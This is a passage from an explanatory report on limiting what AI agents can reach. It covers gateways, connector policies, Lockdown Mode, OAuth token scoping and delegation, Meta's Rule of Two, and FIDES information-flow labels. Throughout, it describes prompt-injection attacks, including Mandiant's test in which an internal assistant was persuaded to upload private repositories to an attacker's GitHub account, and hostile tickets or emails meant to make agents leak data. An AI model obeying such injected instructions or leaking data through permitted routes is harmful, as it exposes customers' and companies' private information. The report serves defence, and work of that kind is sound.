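Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version in 3,621 trials with four models and imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context, the agent's answer contained an exact protected value, or the agent completed a forbidden change. In the main comparison, the gateway reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%.

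The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Not all of this drop was lost legitimate work, because an agent without the gateway could fulfil a request by exposing protected data. When the researchers counted only permitted work that agents completed without such a failure or disclosure, the gateway raised the rate by 21.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). The results are encouraging, but the researchers work for Redpanda, which has its own production version of the gateway, and they wrote the policies for a controlled set of tasks. A company whose policies fit its work less well could lose more legitimate work.

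The gateway also let some information through. In four answers, an agent reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered its context. In another trial, an agent learned something from the number of rows left after filtering. The gateway does not control what an agent writes in its final answer, and it covers only the calls that pass through it. An agent that also has a shell and a key to the database can bypass the gateway. A company that relies on a gateway therefore needs network rules that block direct connections to the database.

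A gateway could also limit how often an agent calls a permitted service, if it keeps a reliable record of earlier calls. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour, with no attacker involved. A list of permitted destinations wouldn't stop this if the service was on the list.

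### Connector groups in Microsoft Power Platform

The checks above apply to one request at a time. Microsoft's Power Platform can also prevent certain combinations of connectors. Employees use the platform to build apps, automated workflows and, through Copilot Studio, agents. By default, every builder can use every connector. An administrator can restrict this with a data policy, which puts each connector into one of three groups: Business, Non-business or Blocked.

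Nobody can use a connector in the Blocked group. An agent can use connectors from the Business group or the Non-business group, but not both. In an example from Microsoft, an administrator puts Salesforce and SharePoint, which stores documents, in Business and puts Gmail in Non-business. An employee can then build a workflow that combines SharePoint with Salesforce, but not with Gmail. SharePoint and Gmail both remain available for other jobs.

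The Business group is meant for sensitive data, but Microsoft's platform enforces the administrator's grouping without inspecting the data. Connectors that nobody has classified go into a default group, normally Non-business. If several policies cover the same agent, the agent can't use a connector that any of them blocks.

The policies cover agents more fully than the word "connector" suggests, because Copilot Studio also represents many of an agent's features as connectors. Microsoft lets administrators control whether agents can:

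- draw on public websites or SharePoint files;
- make web requests;
- start work in response to an event, with no person involved;
- talk to people who haven't signed in;
- appear on a channel such as WhatsApp.

Administrators can allow specific addresses for websites, SharePoint and web requests instead of blocking each feature entirely. Blocking a connector also blocks any MCP tools that depend on it. Microsoft has enforced these policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer exempts any agents.

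If an employee's agent violates a policy, the employee gets an error and can't publish the agent. Enforcement is slower for agents already in use. According to Microsoft's *Data policies*, the platform sends the new policy to each of the company's environments, where apps and agents periodically check for changes. The platform then suspends any that violate the policy and disables connections that use a blocked connector. This usually takes less than an hour but can take 24 hours in extreme cases, so it's a poor way to cut off an agent during an attack.

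A policy change can also stop many useful agents at once. In June 2026, Microsoft began previewing an inventory that shows which connectors each app, workflow and agent uses. An administrator can check it before blocking a connector and warn the teams that would be affected.

The grouping rule works poorly for the retailer's support agent. The agent needs the ticket inbox, customer records, document store and team chat together, so all four must go in Business. If web requests are in Non-business, the agent can no longer use them to track parcels. If the retailer moves them to Business, the grouping no longer separates anything, and the retailer has to rely on the web address filter.

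Even without the web, the ticket inbox and customer records together supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and putting them in separate groups would stop the agent from doing its job. The rule works better where sensitive and public work are different jobs. For instance, an agent that posts on social media rarely needs personnel files.

Microsoft has developed a replacement, called advanced connector policies, that uses a single allowlist instead of the Business and Non-business groups. It blocks every connector that an administrator hasn't approved. Administrators can also allow a connector but turn off some of its actions, and they can block core connectors such as SharePoint, which the older policies couldn't do.

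The status of this replacement is unclear. Microsoft announced its general release in June 2026, but according to a later update to the announcement, reproduced by itelio, Microsoft has disabled the feature and will announce a new date. Either way, companies would still need the older policies for connectors they built themselves and for plain web requests.

The change would give administrators finer control over each connector but remove the rule against mixing certain connectors. Once an administrator has approved both SharePoint and Gmail, the allowlist alone doesn't stop an employee from building an agent that reads data from SharePoint and sends it through Gmail.

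### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Some products offer a single setting that closes many outbound routes at once. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT's enterprise plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as intended for a small number of people with high security needs, such as executives.

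The mode removes a good deal of function. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it has these effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only, which may be old or missing |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Network access for code written in ChatGPT's Canvas editor | Off |
| Images in ordinary answers | May not appear |
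| Uploading files, memory and image generation | Unchanged |

OpenAI doesn't claim that the mode stops prompt injection. A hostile instruction in an uploaded file could still lead ChatGPT to give a wrong answer, but ChatGPT would have fewer ways to send data out. The mode would suit someone analysing confidential files they already have, but not the retailer's support desk, because a stored copy of a tracking page can't show where a parcel is today.

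In company workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically turn off connected apps, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of an action, and not to enable actions that write where an attacker might be able to read, even in a trusted app. For example, a message in a private support channel would carry less risk than one in a channel that includes outside guests, even in the same chat service.

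### When a permitted destination carries data out

If an allowlist of domains includes a trusted service such as GitHub, an agent could still send data to an attacker's account there, because almost anyone can have an account.

In a 2026 test, Mandiant targeted a company's internal AI assistant, which managed code repositories and the automated systems that build and release software. According to Help Net Security, the testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled outside the company. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them there. The network allowed the upload because GitHub was an approved domain.

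The company couldn't have removed GitHub from the list, because the assistant's job involved managing code. Narrowing the permissions on the assistant's own credential would have reduced how much code it could read, but wouldn't have blocked the upload, which used the testers' token. The case comes from a single assessment, so it shows that this route can work but not how often it would succeed.

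EchoLeak also got data out through a permitted service. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can create a path for data theft.

A command may be able to reach a server that isn't on the list. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the server name that the command supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic to check it. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could give a permitted name while connecting somewhere else.

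### Restricting accounts, tenants, methods and recipients

A company can close some of these routes by allowing access to only part of a domain. The right restriction depends on what an outsider could control at the permitted service.

An organisation can limit an agent to particular accounts or repositories within a service. The web version of Claude Code, for example, sends all Git traffic (code uploads and downloads) through a dedicated Anthropic proxy. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with the proxy, not the real GitHub token. The proxy checks the repository and the branch (a separate line of work within it), then adds the real token and forwards the request. A similar proxy would have refused the upload in Mandiant's test, as long as the assistant had no other route to GitHub. It would also refuse a legitimate contribution to another organisation's open-source project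 until someone added that repository to the allowed list.

A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service. If a company permits connections only to its own tenant, an agent can't use an approved connector to send data to an outsider's tenant on the same service. Power Platform's data policies don't enforce this by themselves, because they classify the connector and not the account used to sign in. Microsoft's separate tenant isolation control blocks connections between tenants. A Microsoft notice reposted by PUPUWEB (2026) set 1 February 2026 as the date for turning it on by default. Administrators can change the setting, and may have to if their company shares workflows with a subsidiary or supplier in another tenant.

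OpenAI lets Codex users restrict which domains the agent can contact and which types of web request it can make. An agent that only reads documentation does not need the types that upload data. Blocking them is only a partial defence, because a request to read a page can still carry data in the web address.

The retailer could let its agent send replies only to the customer who opened the ticket. Malicious instructions in a ticket then couldn't make the agent email customer records to a new address. But an attacker who opened the ticket could still receive the records in a reply.

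Most of these restrictions require a check that can read the request. A company can add one by replacing Claude Code's proxy with one that decrypts traffic. Anthropic warns that its own domain lists then stop applying to that traffic, so a mistake in the new proxy's rules could give the agent wider access than before. The new proxy would also handle unencrypted passwords and customer data, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. For a support agent with a few connectors, putting the check in each tool is simpler because the recipient and account are already visible there as arguments.

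### A connection list for the support agent

The retailer can now write down what its agent may connect to and why. In this version, a gateway enforces the detailed rules, and a firewall blocks every other route out of the agent's server.

| Connection | Permitted | Refused | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket inbox | Read tickets, reply to the person who opened one, set ordinary labels | New recipients, the "refund approved" label | The agent has to answer customers, but that label makes the finance department's automation pay out |
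| Customer records | Look up customers and orders, add account notes | Bulk exports, changes to contact details | Most tickets need an order, but a changed email address can let someone take over an account |
| Document store | Manuals and refund rules | Every other folder, including the one with the warehouse key | These documents contain the answers that customers need |
| Team chat | The support team's channel in the retailer's own workspace | Other channels and other companies' workspaces | The agent sometimes needs to ask a colleague |
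| Web | Tracking pages of the retailer's two couriers | Every other address | Customers ask where their parcels are |

The retailer can replace the general web tool with one that accepts only an order number. The new tool finds the tracking number in the order record and builds the web address itself, so the agent can't put text into the address.

The effect on the agent's work varies from ticket to ticket.

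| Ticket | Result under the list |
|---|---|
| A parcel is late with one of the two couriers | Works |
| A parcel is late with a seller's own courier | Breaks, so an employee has to check the courier's site |
| A customer disputes a charge | The agent can explain the charge, but an employee has to approve any refund |
| A product is faulty and its manual is in the document store | Works |
| A product is faulty and its manual is only on the manufacturer's site | Breaks until the retailer copies the manual or permits the site |
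| A customer sends a link to photos of the damage | Breaks, so the customer has to attach the photos |
| A customer wants to change their email address | Breaks, so an employee has to make the change |
| A customer asks for a copy of the reply to go to a relative | Breaks, so the customer has to forward it |

Some of these losses are easy to repair. Copying popular manuals into the document store takes little work and opens no new connection. Permitting links to customers' photos would be harder to justify, because customers use many different file-sharing sites, and anyone can open an account on one. The retailer should count how many tickets of each kind it gets before deciding, since a rule may be worth keeping if it blocks work on one ticket a month but not if it blocks fifty a day.

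The list would stop a hostile ticket from getting the agent to send customer records to an unknown website, pay a refund through the label or read the warehouse key. It wouldn't stop the agent from looking up another customer and including that person's address in a reply to the attacker, because the list has to permit both the lookup and the reply. To prevent that, the retailer has to limit which customers' records the agent can open while working on the ticket.

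## Limiting what an agent's credentials allow

The retailer's connection list lets its support agent look up customers, but the customer database can still reject a particular lookup based on the token sent with the request. A hostile ticket can do less damage if that token covers one customer's orders for a few minutes than if it gives access to the whole database until someone revokes the token.

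### The fields of a token

Many tokens are short pieces of signed text with named fields. The signature lets a system detect any alteration, so an agent can't widen its own token by editing it. For a ticket about a late parcel, the retailer might use these fields:

| Field | What it specifies | Value for this ticket | What a system can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (sub) | Whose authority the request uses | The support employee | Records this employee may not open |
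| Actor (act) | Who is using that authority | The support agent | Actions the employee may take only in person |
| Audience (aud) | Where the token works | The customer database | The same token at any other system |
| Scope (scope) | Which operations it permits | Reading orders | A change to an email address |
| Expiry (exp) | When it stops working | Five minutes after issue | A stolen token used the next day |

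Each field in a token can stop a chain of access at a different point. The audience field stops a token for the customer database from working on the warehouse system. It wouldn't have stopped the Drift thefts, because the attacker used the stolen tokens on the Salesforce systems they were meant for. A short expiry could have helped, unless the attacker could also renew the tokens.

Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying an agent's credentials to a private cryptographic key, so that a thief would need the key as well. It calls static API keys, the passwords that many programs use, an "antipattern" for agents. These keys don't identify their user, typically last a long time and are hard to replace.

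A token that covers several systems can allow more than its fields suggest. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that a request listing several scopes and several systems covers every scope at every system. Suppose the support agent needs to read customer records and write replies in the ticket inbox. A single token for both jobs would let it read and write in both systems, so it could also change customer records. Two separate tokens would give it only the two permissions it needs.

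A scope such as "read orders" normally covers every customer's orders. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) allows a request to include structured details as well as scopes, which the retailer could use to limit access to one customer. The customer database would have to support and enforce that limit, which older software may not do.

### A credential for one ticket

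OpenAI recommends giving each task its own token and exchanging it for narrower, short-lived credentials when the agent needs a particular system. For the support agent, this could work as follows:

1. The employee signs in through the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts.
2. The employee gives the agent a ticket. An authorization server issues a task token that identifies the employee, the agent and the ticket. The ticket system supplies the customer's account number.
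3. When the agent needs an order, the host sends the task token and the agent's own credential to the authorization server. It asks for permission to read this customer's orders in the customer database.
4. The server checks both credentials and the company's policy, then issues a token for that purpose.
5. The database checks the token's signature, audience, scope, customer and expiry, and returns the order.
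6. The database token expires soon afterwards. The task token expires when the ticket closes.

The account number has to come from the ticket system rather than the model, because a hostile customer message could cause the model to request a token for someone else's account. The drawback is that an employee has to handle honest requests about another account, such as a spouse's.

Steps 3 and 4 are a token exchange, a method that became an internet standard in January 2020. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a web server receives a user's token and exchanges it for one that works only at one backend service and expires after 60 seconds.

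A token exchange can hide the agent's involvement. If the host sends only the employee's token, the new token identifies only the employee, and the database can't distinguish the agent's requests from the employee's. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. If the host also sends the agent's credential, the server can issue a token that identifies both, which they call delegation. Delegation suits agents better because the database can apply stricter rules to the agent and record its part in the request. But the standard allows the server to issue either kind of token.

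The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower. It defines how to ask for a token and leaves the decision to the server's policy. If the server doesn't verify who is asking, anyone with one stolen token may be able to exchange it for tokens to other systems. A token's optional "may_act" field specifies who may act for its subject, so the server can refuse everyone else.

The model doesn't need to see these tokens, because the host can attach them to its calls. Kasselman and colleagues would bar the model from all access to credentials, so that hostile text can't make it reveal them. This wouldn't protect the warehouse key in the retailer's setup guide, because the key is ordinary text that the model can read.

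Task credentials add operational work. At 10,000 tickets a day and three systems per ticket, the retailer's authorization server would handle at least 30,000 exchanges a day, and a server outage would stop the agent's work on every ticket. A 60-second token might expire while the agent waits for a slow step, so the host must be able to request another.

Microsoft recommends keeping each agent's identity stable and putting time limits on its privileges, which avoids creating a new account for every task. It warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice unless it expires automatically.

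### Permissions shared by the user and the agent

When an agent acts under an employee's identity, it should have only the permissions that both the employee and the agent hold. Surapani and colleagues explain that both limits matter because a user may ask for something company policy forbids the agent to do, and the company may give the agent tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use.

| Permission | Trainee | Head of support | Agent | Agent run by trainee | Agent run by head |
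|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payment history | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read staff reviews | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Allowing a database request only when both the agent and the employee running it have permission prevents two kinds of misuse. If the database checked only the agent's permissions, a trainee who isn't allowed to read payment histories could read them through the agent, which is known as the confused deputy problem. If it checked only the employee's permissions, malicious instructions in a support ticket could get the agent to open staff reviews whenever it was run by the head of support, who can read them.

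The head of support loses some convenience because the agent can't help with staff reviews. The trainee can still do everything the job allows, but may have to pass more billing disputes to a colleague.

The intersection can still be much too broad for a particular ticket. The head of support and the agent are both allowed to read any customer's payment history, so an attacker could submit a ticket requesting anyone's. The retailer therefore needs a third limit, based on the task. The token should allow only U ∩ A ∩ T, where U is the user's permissions, A is the agent's permissions and T is the permissions the task needs. At night, when the agent works under its own identity with no employee present, only A ∩ T remains, so the task limit matters more.

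### One GitHub token and three tasks

In the GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, an agent needs two read-only tools to summarise one repository's issues. But a classic personal access token with the broad "repo" scope gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can reach.

The excess access grows with the number of repositories. If the user can reach 50 repositories and every tool works in each, the token allows about 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, while the task needs only two. Of these, 16 × 50 = 800 can make changes.

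GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to chosen repositories and operations. Parkinson and colleagues write that a token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository.

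| Token | Summarise issues | Fix the build | Update a second repository | Can hostile text reach other private repositories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, with the "repo" scope | Works | Works | Works | Yes, all the user's |
| Read-only, one repository | Works | Breaks | Breaks | No |
| Read and write, one repository | Works | Works | Breaks | No |
| A new token for each task | Works | Works | Works | Only those the task includes |

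Issuing a new token for each task gives the best result in this comparison, but a person or a program has to decide what access each task needs. Users who have to do this themselves may go back to the classic token.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent start with a small baseline of access and temporarily gain more within limits set by its owner. Each addition would expire automatically and use up part of a budget for as long as the agent held it. More powerful access would use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent could see how much each addition uses and return access early. They haven't tested how well this works.

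### Scopes that accumulate under MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization rules, revised on 28 July 2026, let an agent start with little access and request more. When an MCP client first connects without a token, the server rejects the request and should list the scopes the client needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic functions, so a server whose list is too long gives its clients too much access from the start.

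If the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should refuse and list the missing scopes. The client then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. For example, the support agent might need permission to read orders for its first ticket, read payments for its second and add account notes for its third. By the fourth ticket, about another late parcel, the agent would need only one scope but its token would have all three.

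This rule prevents false denials. A server may specify only the scopes for the current operation, so a client that requested only those could lose its earlier permissions and have to interrupt the user again. But the rule also causes access to grow over the life of a connection. To limit this growth, a retailer that controls its own host could discard the token after each ticket and start again with the smallest set of scopes.

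Clients may also request refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire. The authorization server decides whether to issue one. Tabata considers refresh tokens useful for agents that keep working long after the user's last action, and notes that the July revision mostly clarifies established OAuth practice. But anyone who steals a usable refresh token can get around a short expiry on the access token.

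### Cross App Access

With ordinary OAuth, an employee connects two applications directly, and the company's identity provider has no record of the connection. This is how a Vercel employee could give Context.ai's office suite broad access to a work account. The draft by Parecki and colleagues defines Cross App Access, which makes the identity provider part of the decision to allow a connection.

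In the draft's example, a company's wiki needs to read messages from the company's chat service. An employee signs in to the wiki through the identity provider. The wiki then requests a signed grant from the identity provider, addressed to the chat service's authorization server. It exchanges the grant at that server for an access token, which it uses to request the messages.

The identity provider and the chat service each apply their own policy. If the wiki requests access to current messages and the message history, the identity provider can grant only current messages, and the chat service can narrow the access further or refuse it. The employee sees no separate consent screen at the chat service. The method works only if both applications already trust the same identity provider for sign-in.

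Version 04 of the draft, dated 21 May 2026, was a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It covers how to identify the user and the application but leaves open how to process an agent's separate credential and whether the resulting grant should include the agent. A chat service may therefore be unable to apply different rules to two agents in the same application.

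Companies have begun to use the method before the standard is finished. On 18 June 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced that an extension built on Cross App Access was stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic had added it to Claude, and Microsoft to its code editor, Visual Studio Code. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it on their servers.

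Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a beta for its business customers. HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow are among those adopting it, and one customer reports providing connectors to 2,000 employees through Okta. Checking with the identity provider takes no effort from the employee, so administrators can use shorter-lived tokens, and someone who leaves the company loses access sooner.

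Central control can also replace broad credentials. Supabase's security chief says teams could previously use its product through Claude only if they were organisation owners or handed out personal access tokens. These accounts come from the suppliers and customers themselves, and none measures a reduction in excess access or theft.

Administrators can require a connector to go through the identity provider, which keeps employees from linking a personal account to it. The requirement might not stop someone from approving an ordinary OAuth request from an unrelated application, as someone did at Vercel. Administrators would still need to restrict those approvals in the company's email and document services.

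### Drafts on agent identity

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues covers the agent's own identity. The group, which includes employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, proposes combining existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. Each agent would have exactly one identifier, with credentials that prove it controls that identifier. The system issuing the credentials could check the agent's software and the environment it runs in before issuing them and again at each renewal, so an altered agent might fail to get a new credential.

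Version 03 of the document by Kasselman and colleagues appeared on 6 July 2026. By 9 September, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own draft. Adoption commits the group to working on the subject, but doesn't show that companies use the design or that its details are settled.

### Delegation between agents

When one agent passes work to another, the permissions for that work should stay the same or shrink. Otherwise an agent could gain access by asking an agent with more permissions to act for it. Surapani and colleagues therefore want authority to narrow along the whole route from the user to the final tool.

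Suppose a support employee is allowed to read orders and charges. The support agent is allowed to do the same and also add notes. It asks the billing agent, which is allowed to read charges and pay refunds, to explain a charge.

| Step | Permissions held by the person or agent | Permissions available for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Read orders, read charges | Read orders, read charges |
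| Support agent | Read orders, read charges, add notes | Read orders, read charges |
| Billing agent | Read charges, pay refunds | Read charges |

The billing agent can explain the charge but can't pay a refund, even if the ticket contains a malicious instruction to pay one. If the billing agent used its full permissions, the support agent could trigger a payment that the employee isn't authorized to make.

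This rule can also block useful specialist agents. The billing agent might need a card processor's records, which neither the employee nor the support agent may open. As a deliberate exception, the retailer could let the billing agent use its own authority to read those records for one fixed service, which returns a short explanation and keeps the records private. The retailer should check what each explanation could reveal.

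The authorization server has to enforce the rule by narrowing the permissions each time it issues a token for the next agent, because current tokens don't enforce it on their own. A token can list earlier agents inside its actor field, but Jones and colleagues specify that systems must consider only the current actor and the token's main fields when granting access. The payment system therefore can't refuse a request merely because the token lists an earlier agent that reads strangers' messages.

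Other IETF drafts try to make delegation more consistent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that different token types have no common way to represent an agent acting for a user. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the record of who passed a request to whom. A verified record would help an investigator, but a company would still have to decide what each agent may do.

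The problem is harder when a request crosses into another organisation. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, writes that limits such as "read-only" rarely carry over. Kolhe works on agent security products at Okta, which sells a remedy, but the difficulty is real because each organisation sets its own scopes and policies.

### Systems with only one broad account

Some older systems can't check a narrow token. The retailer's warehouse software might accept only one service account, which can read and change all stock. Kasselman and colleagues suggest exchanging the agent's modern credential for one that the older system accepts. The company can then keep the service account's credential away from the agent, but the exchange can't add limits that the warehouse software doesn't support.

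The retailer could put a small service in front of the warehouse software. The service would hold the old key, check the agent's narrow token and allow only one kind of request, such as looking up whether an item is in stock. Every request would still reach the warehouse software under the same account, so the service would have to record which agent and employee were involved. Anyone who obtained the old key could bypass the service, and the retailer would have to extend it whenever the agent needed a new function.

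If the software allows several accounts, the retailer could create a read-only account for stock questions and a separate one for corrections. Microsoft advises designing roles around small units of work like these. It also warns against sharing a secret among agents, because the retailer then can't tell which agent used it and has trouble revoking a single agent's access.

### What a narrow token can't prevent

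A narrow token doesn't prevent misuse of the access it grants. A support agent restricted to one customer's record could still add a false note to that record or give the customer wrong advice.

OpenAI warns that a task may continue after its credential is revoked. For example, if the support agent has already submitted a refund, revoking its token won't recall the payment. OpenAI also warns that ending a task may leave tokens working at other services. Jones and colleagues note that a token exchange creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so revoking a task token may leave the tokens obtained with it valid. A company needs to be able to stop the task and revoke each credential separately.

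News of a revocation can also arrive too late to help. In the Drift breach, the attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases on 17 August 2025, Drift's credentials were revoked on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard on 23 August. Kolhe cites the delay between revocation and notice to argue that companies need a shared, immediate signal, but even a signal sent on 20 August would have come too late to stop the copying.

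Parkinson and colleagues point out that information also stays in an agent's context after the permission used to obtain it expires. The support agent might read one customer's payment history, lose access a minute later and then copy the history into a reply to someone else. The customer database can't prevent this because the agent doesn't need to contact it again.

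## Rules on what may be combined in one session

A company that wants to stop an agent from copying a payment history into the wrong reply needs a rule that depends on what the agent has already read. Consultancies and banks have such rules for people. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash set one out formally as the Chinese Wall policy. A consultant may start with any client's confidential files, but after opening one oil company's files, may not open a competitor's. The consultant may still open a bank's files, because the bank doesn't compete with the oil company. The policy also restricts what the consultant writes, since notes on one client could otherwise reach a competitor's adviser.

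Under a related rule, dynamic separation of duty, an employee may hold both the role that requests payments and the role that approves them, but can't use both in one session. The usual version checks only the roles in use at that moment. This isn't enough for an agent, because a private record stays in its context after it loses permission to read that record.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit for each session. An agent should have at most two of these properties:

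- it can process untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, with a person approving its actions or another reliable check validating them. A session counts as new only if it starts with a fresh context. The three properties resemble the lethal trifecta, but the last one also covers changes such as deleting a ticket.

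Meta's main example is an agent that manages someone's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each option makes the agent less useful. If it reads mail only from trusted senders, for instance, it can't summarise the rest of the inbox.

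An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session, if it does so in a safe order. It might research competitors' prices on the web, then lose external communication and gain access to the company's sales figures. A hostile web page may still be in its context when it opens the figures, but the agent can no longer send them out. It can't regain external communication in that session, so a person would have to send the finished report.

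A session with only two of the properties can still cause harm. An agent that reads public reviews and posts replies could post spam, even without access to private data. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover spam, agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it fits poorly with background work, where nobody is available to approve actions. The rule also treats one customer's order and the whole customer database alike, as private data, although losing the database would do much more harm. Meta doesn't report how many attacks the rule stops or how many tasks it blocks.

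### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues build the Rule of Two into elastic least privilege, their October 2026 proposal for lending agents extra access. Each agent starts with baseline access and can draw on its budget to borrow more, within limits set by its owner. The company's security team also sets a ceiling, a list of combinations that no session may contain.

The agent receives any permission above its baseline as a temporary lease. In the paper's example, the longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, which gives 60 minutes for a reading permission and 20 for a writing permission. When the lease ends, the permission expires, but its properties stay with the session. An agent that has read a private file still counts as having had sensitive data until the software discards its context. The agent can't remove these properties by requesting a new session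 or launching another agent, because only the owner can start a session and any new agent inherits the properties.

The system also raises the price of everything the agent has borrowed as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It multiplies the price by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of the combination's properties that the session has already had.

| Properties the session has had | p | Multiplier |
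|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | None, because the system refuses the request |

Suppose a coding agent's baseline lets it read issues in a public repository, which counts as untrusted input. Permission to read the repository's code has a weight of 1, so it uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to change the code has a weight of 3 and adds a second property, which raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 3. Holding both permissions then uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, and the rate for the reading permission doubles. An agent that can see these rates has a reason to find the fault before it asks to change anything. In the paper's simulation, an agent that did this and returned both permissions promptly used 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have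 used 240.

In a simulated attack, an issue contains instructions for the agent to gather private code and publish it. The system refuses permission to publish because the session has already received untrusted input and sensitive data. The agent's budget later runs out, and the system withdraws the agent's access to the private code. When the agent asks again to publish, the system still refuses, because the code may remain in the agent's context. The budget alone would not have prevented the theft, because it let the agent keep access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, and copying a file takes seconds.

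Nobody has evaluated the proposal yet. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate it, and no one has shown that agents respond sensibly to the prices. The ceiling works only if the company has labelled every tool correctly and every route to its systems passes through the software that issues permissions. The ceiling would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception or a trusted process prepared a clean copy for a separate session.

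### FIDES and labels that follow the data

Session rules treat everything an agent has read as one mixture. A finer method labels each piece of data and carries the labels through the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system with two kinds of label. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces were, and only people who could read both may read it.

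These labels could catch the attack that the retailer's connection list had to allow, in which customer A's ticket asks the support agent for customer B's address.

| Data | Trusted | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| A's ticket | No | A and support staff |
| A's order | Yes | A and support staff |
| B's address | Yes | B and support staff |
| A reply based on A's ticket and order | No | A and support staff |
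| A reply that also contains B's address | No | Support staff |

A confidentiality rule allows a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it. The agent could therefore send A the first reply but not the second.

FIDES can also require that nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take an important action. This rule would stop an ordinary agent from taking any important action after reading an untrusted ticket, because the ticket may have influenced everything the agent does next. FIDES avoids much of this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. The model sees only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs a summary, a separate model with no tools writes one, and FIDES stores it behind another placeholder.

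When the main model's next step depends on what the text contains, it can query the separate model for a restricted answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The separate model returns only yes or no. If it returns yes, it then extracts the details into a form that goes straight to the calendar tool. A hostile email could cause a wrong answer or supply a false time, but it couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox.

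Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in simulated office, travel, banking and team-chat tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and enforcing the rules as well reduced it to zero. The rules also stopped every attack on an agent that hid nothing, so the benefit of hiding text is that the agent can do more work. The table gives the share of tasks each version completed without an attack.

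| Version of the agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Team chat | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Rules, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise the gain of 8 percentage points over rules alone, but the agent still completed far fewer tasks than it did without a defence. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with placeholders. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. The rules themselves caused other losses. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. The right sequence of actions depends on the data's contents in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43%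 of the team-chat tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks.

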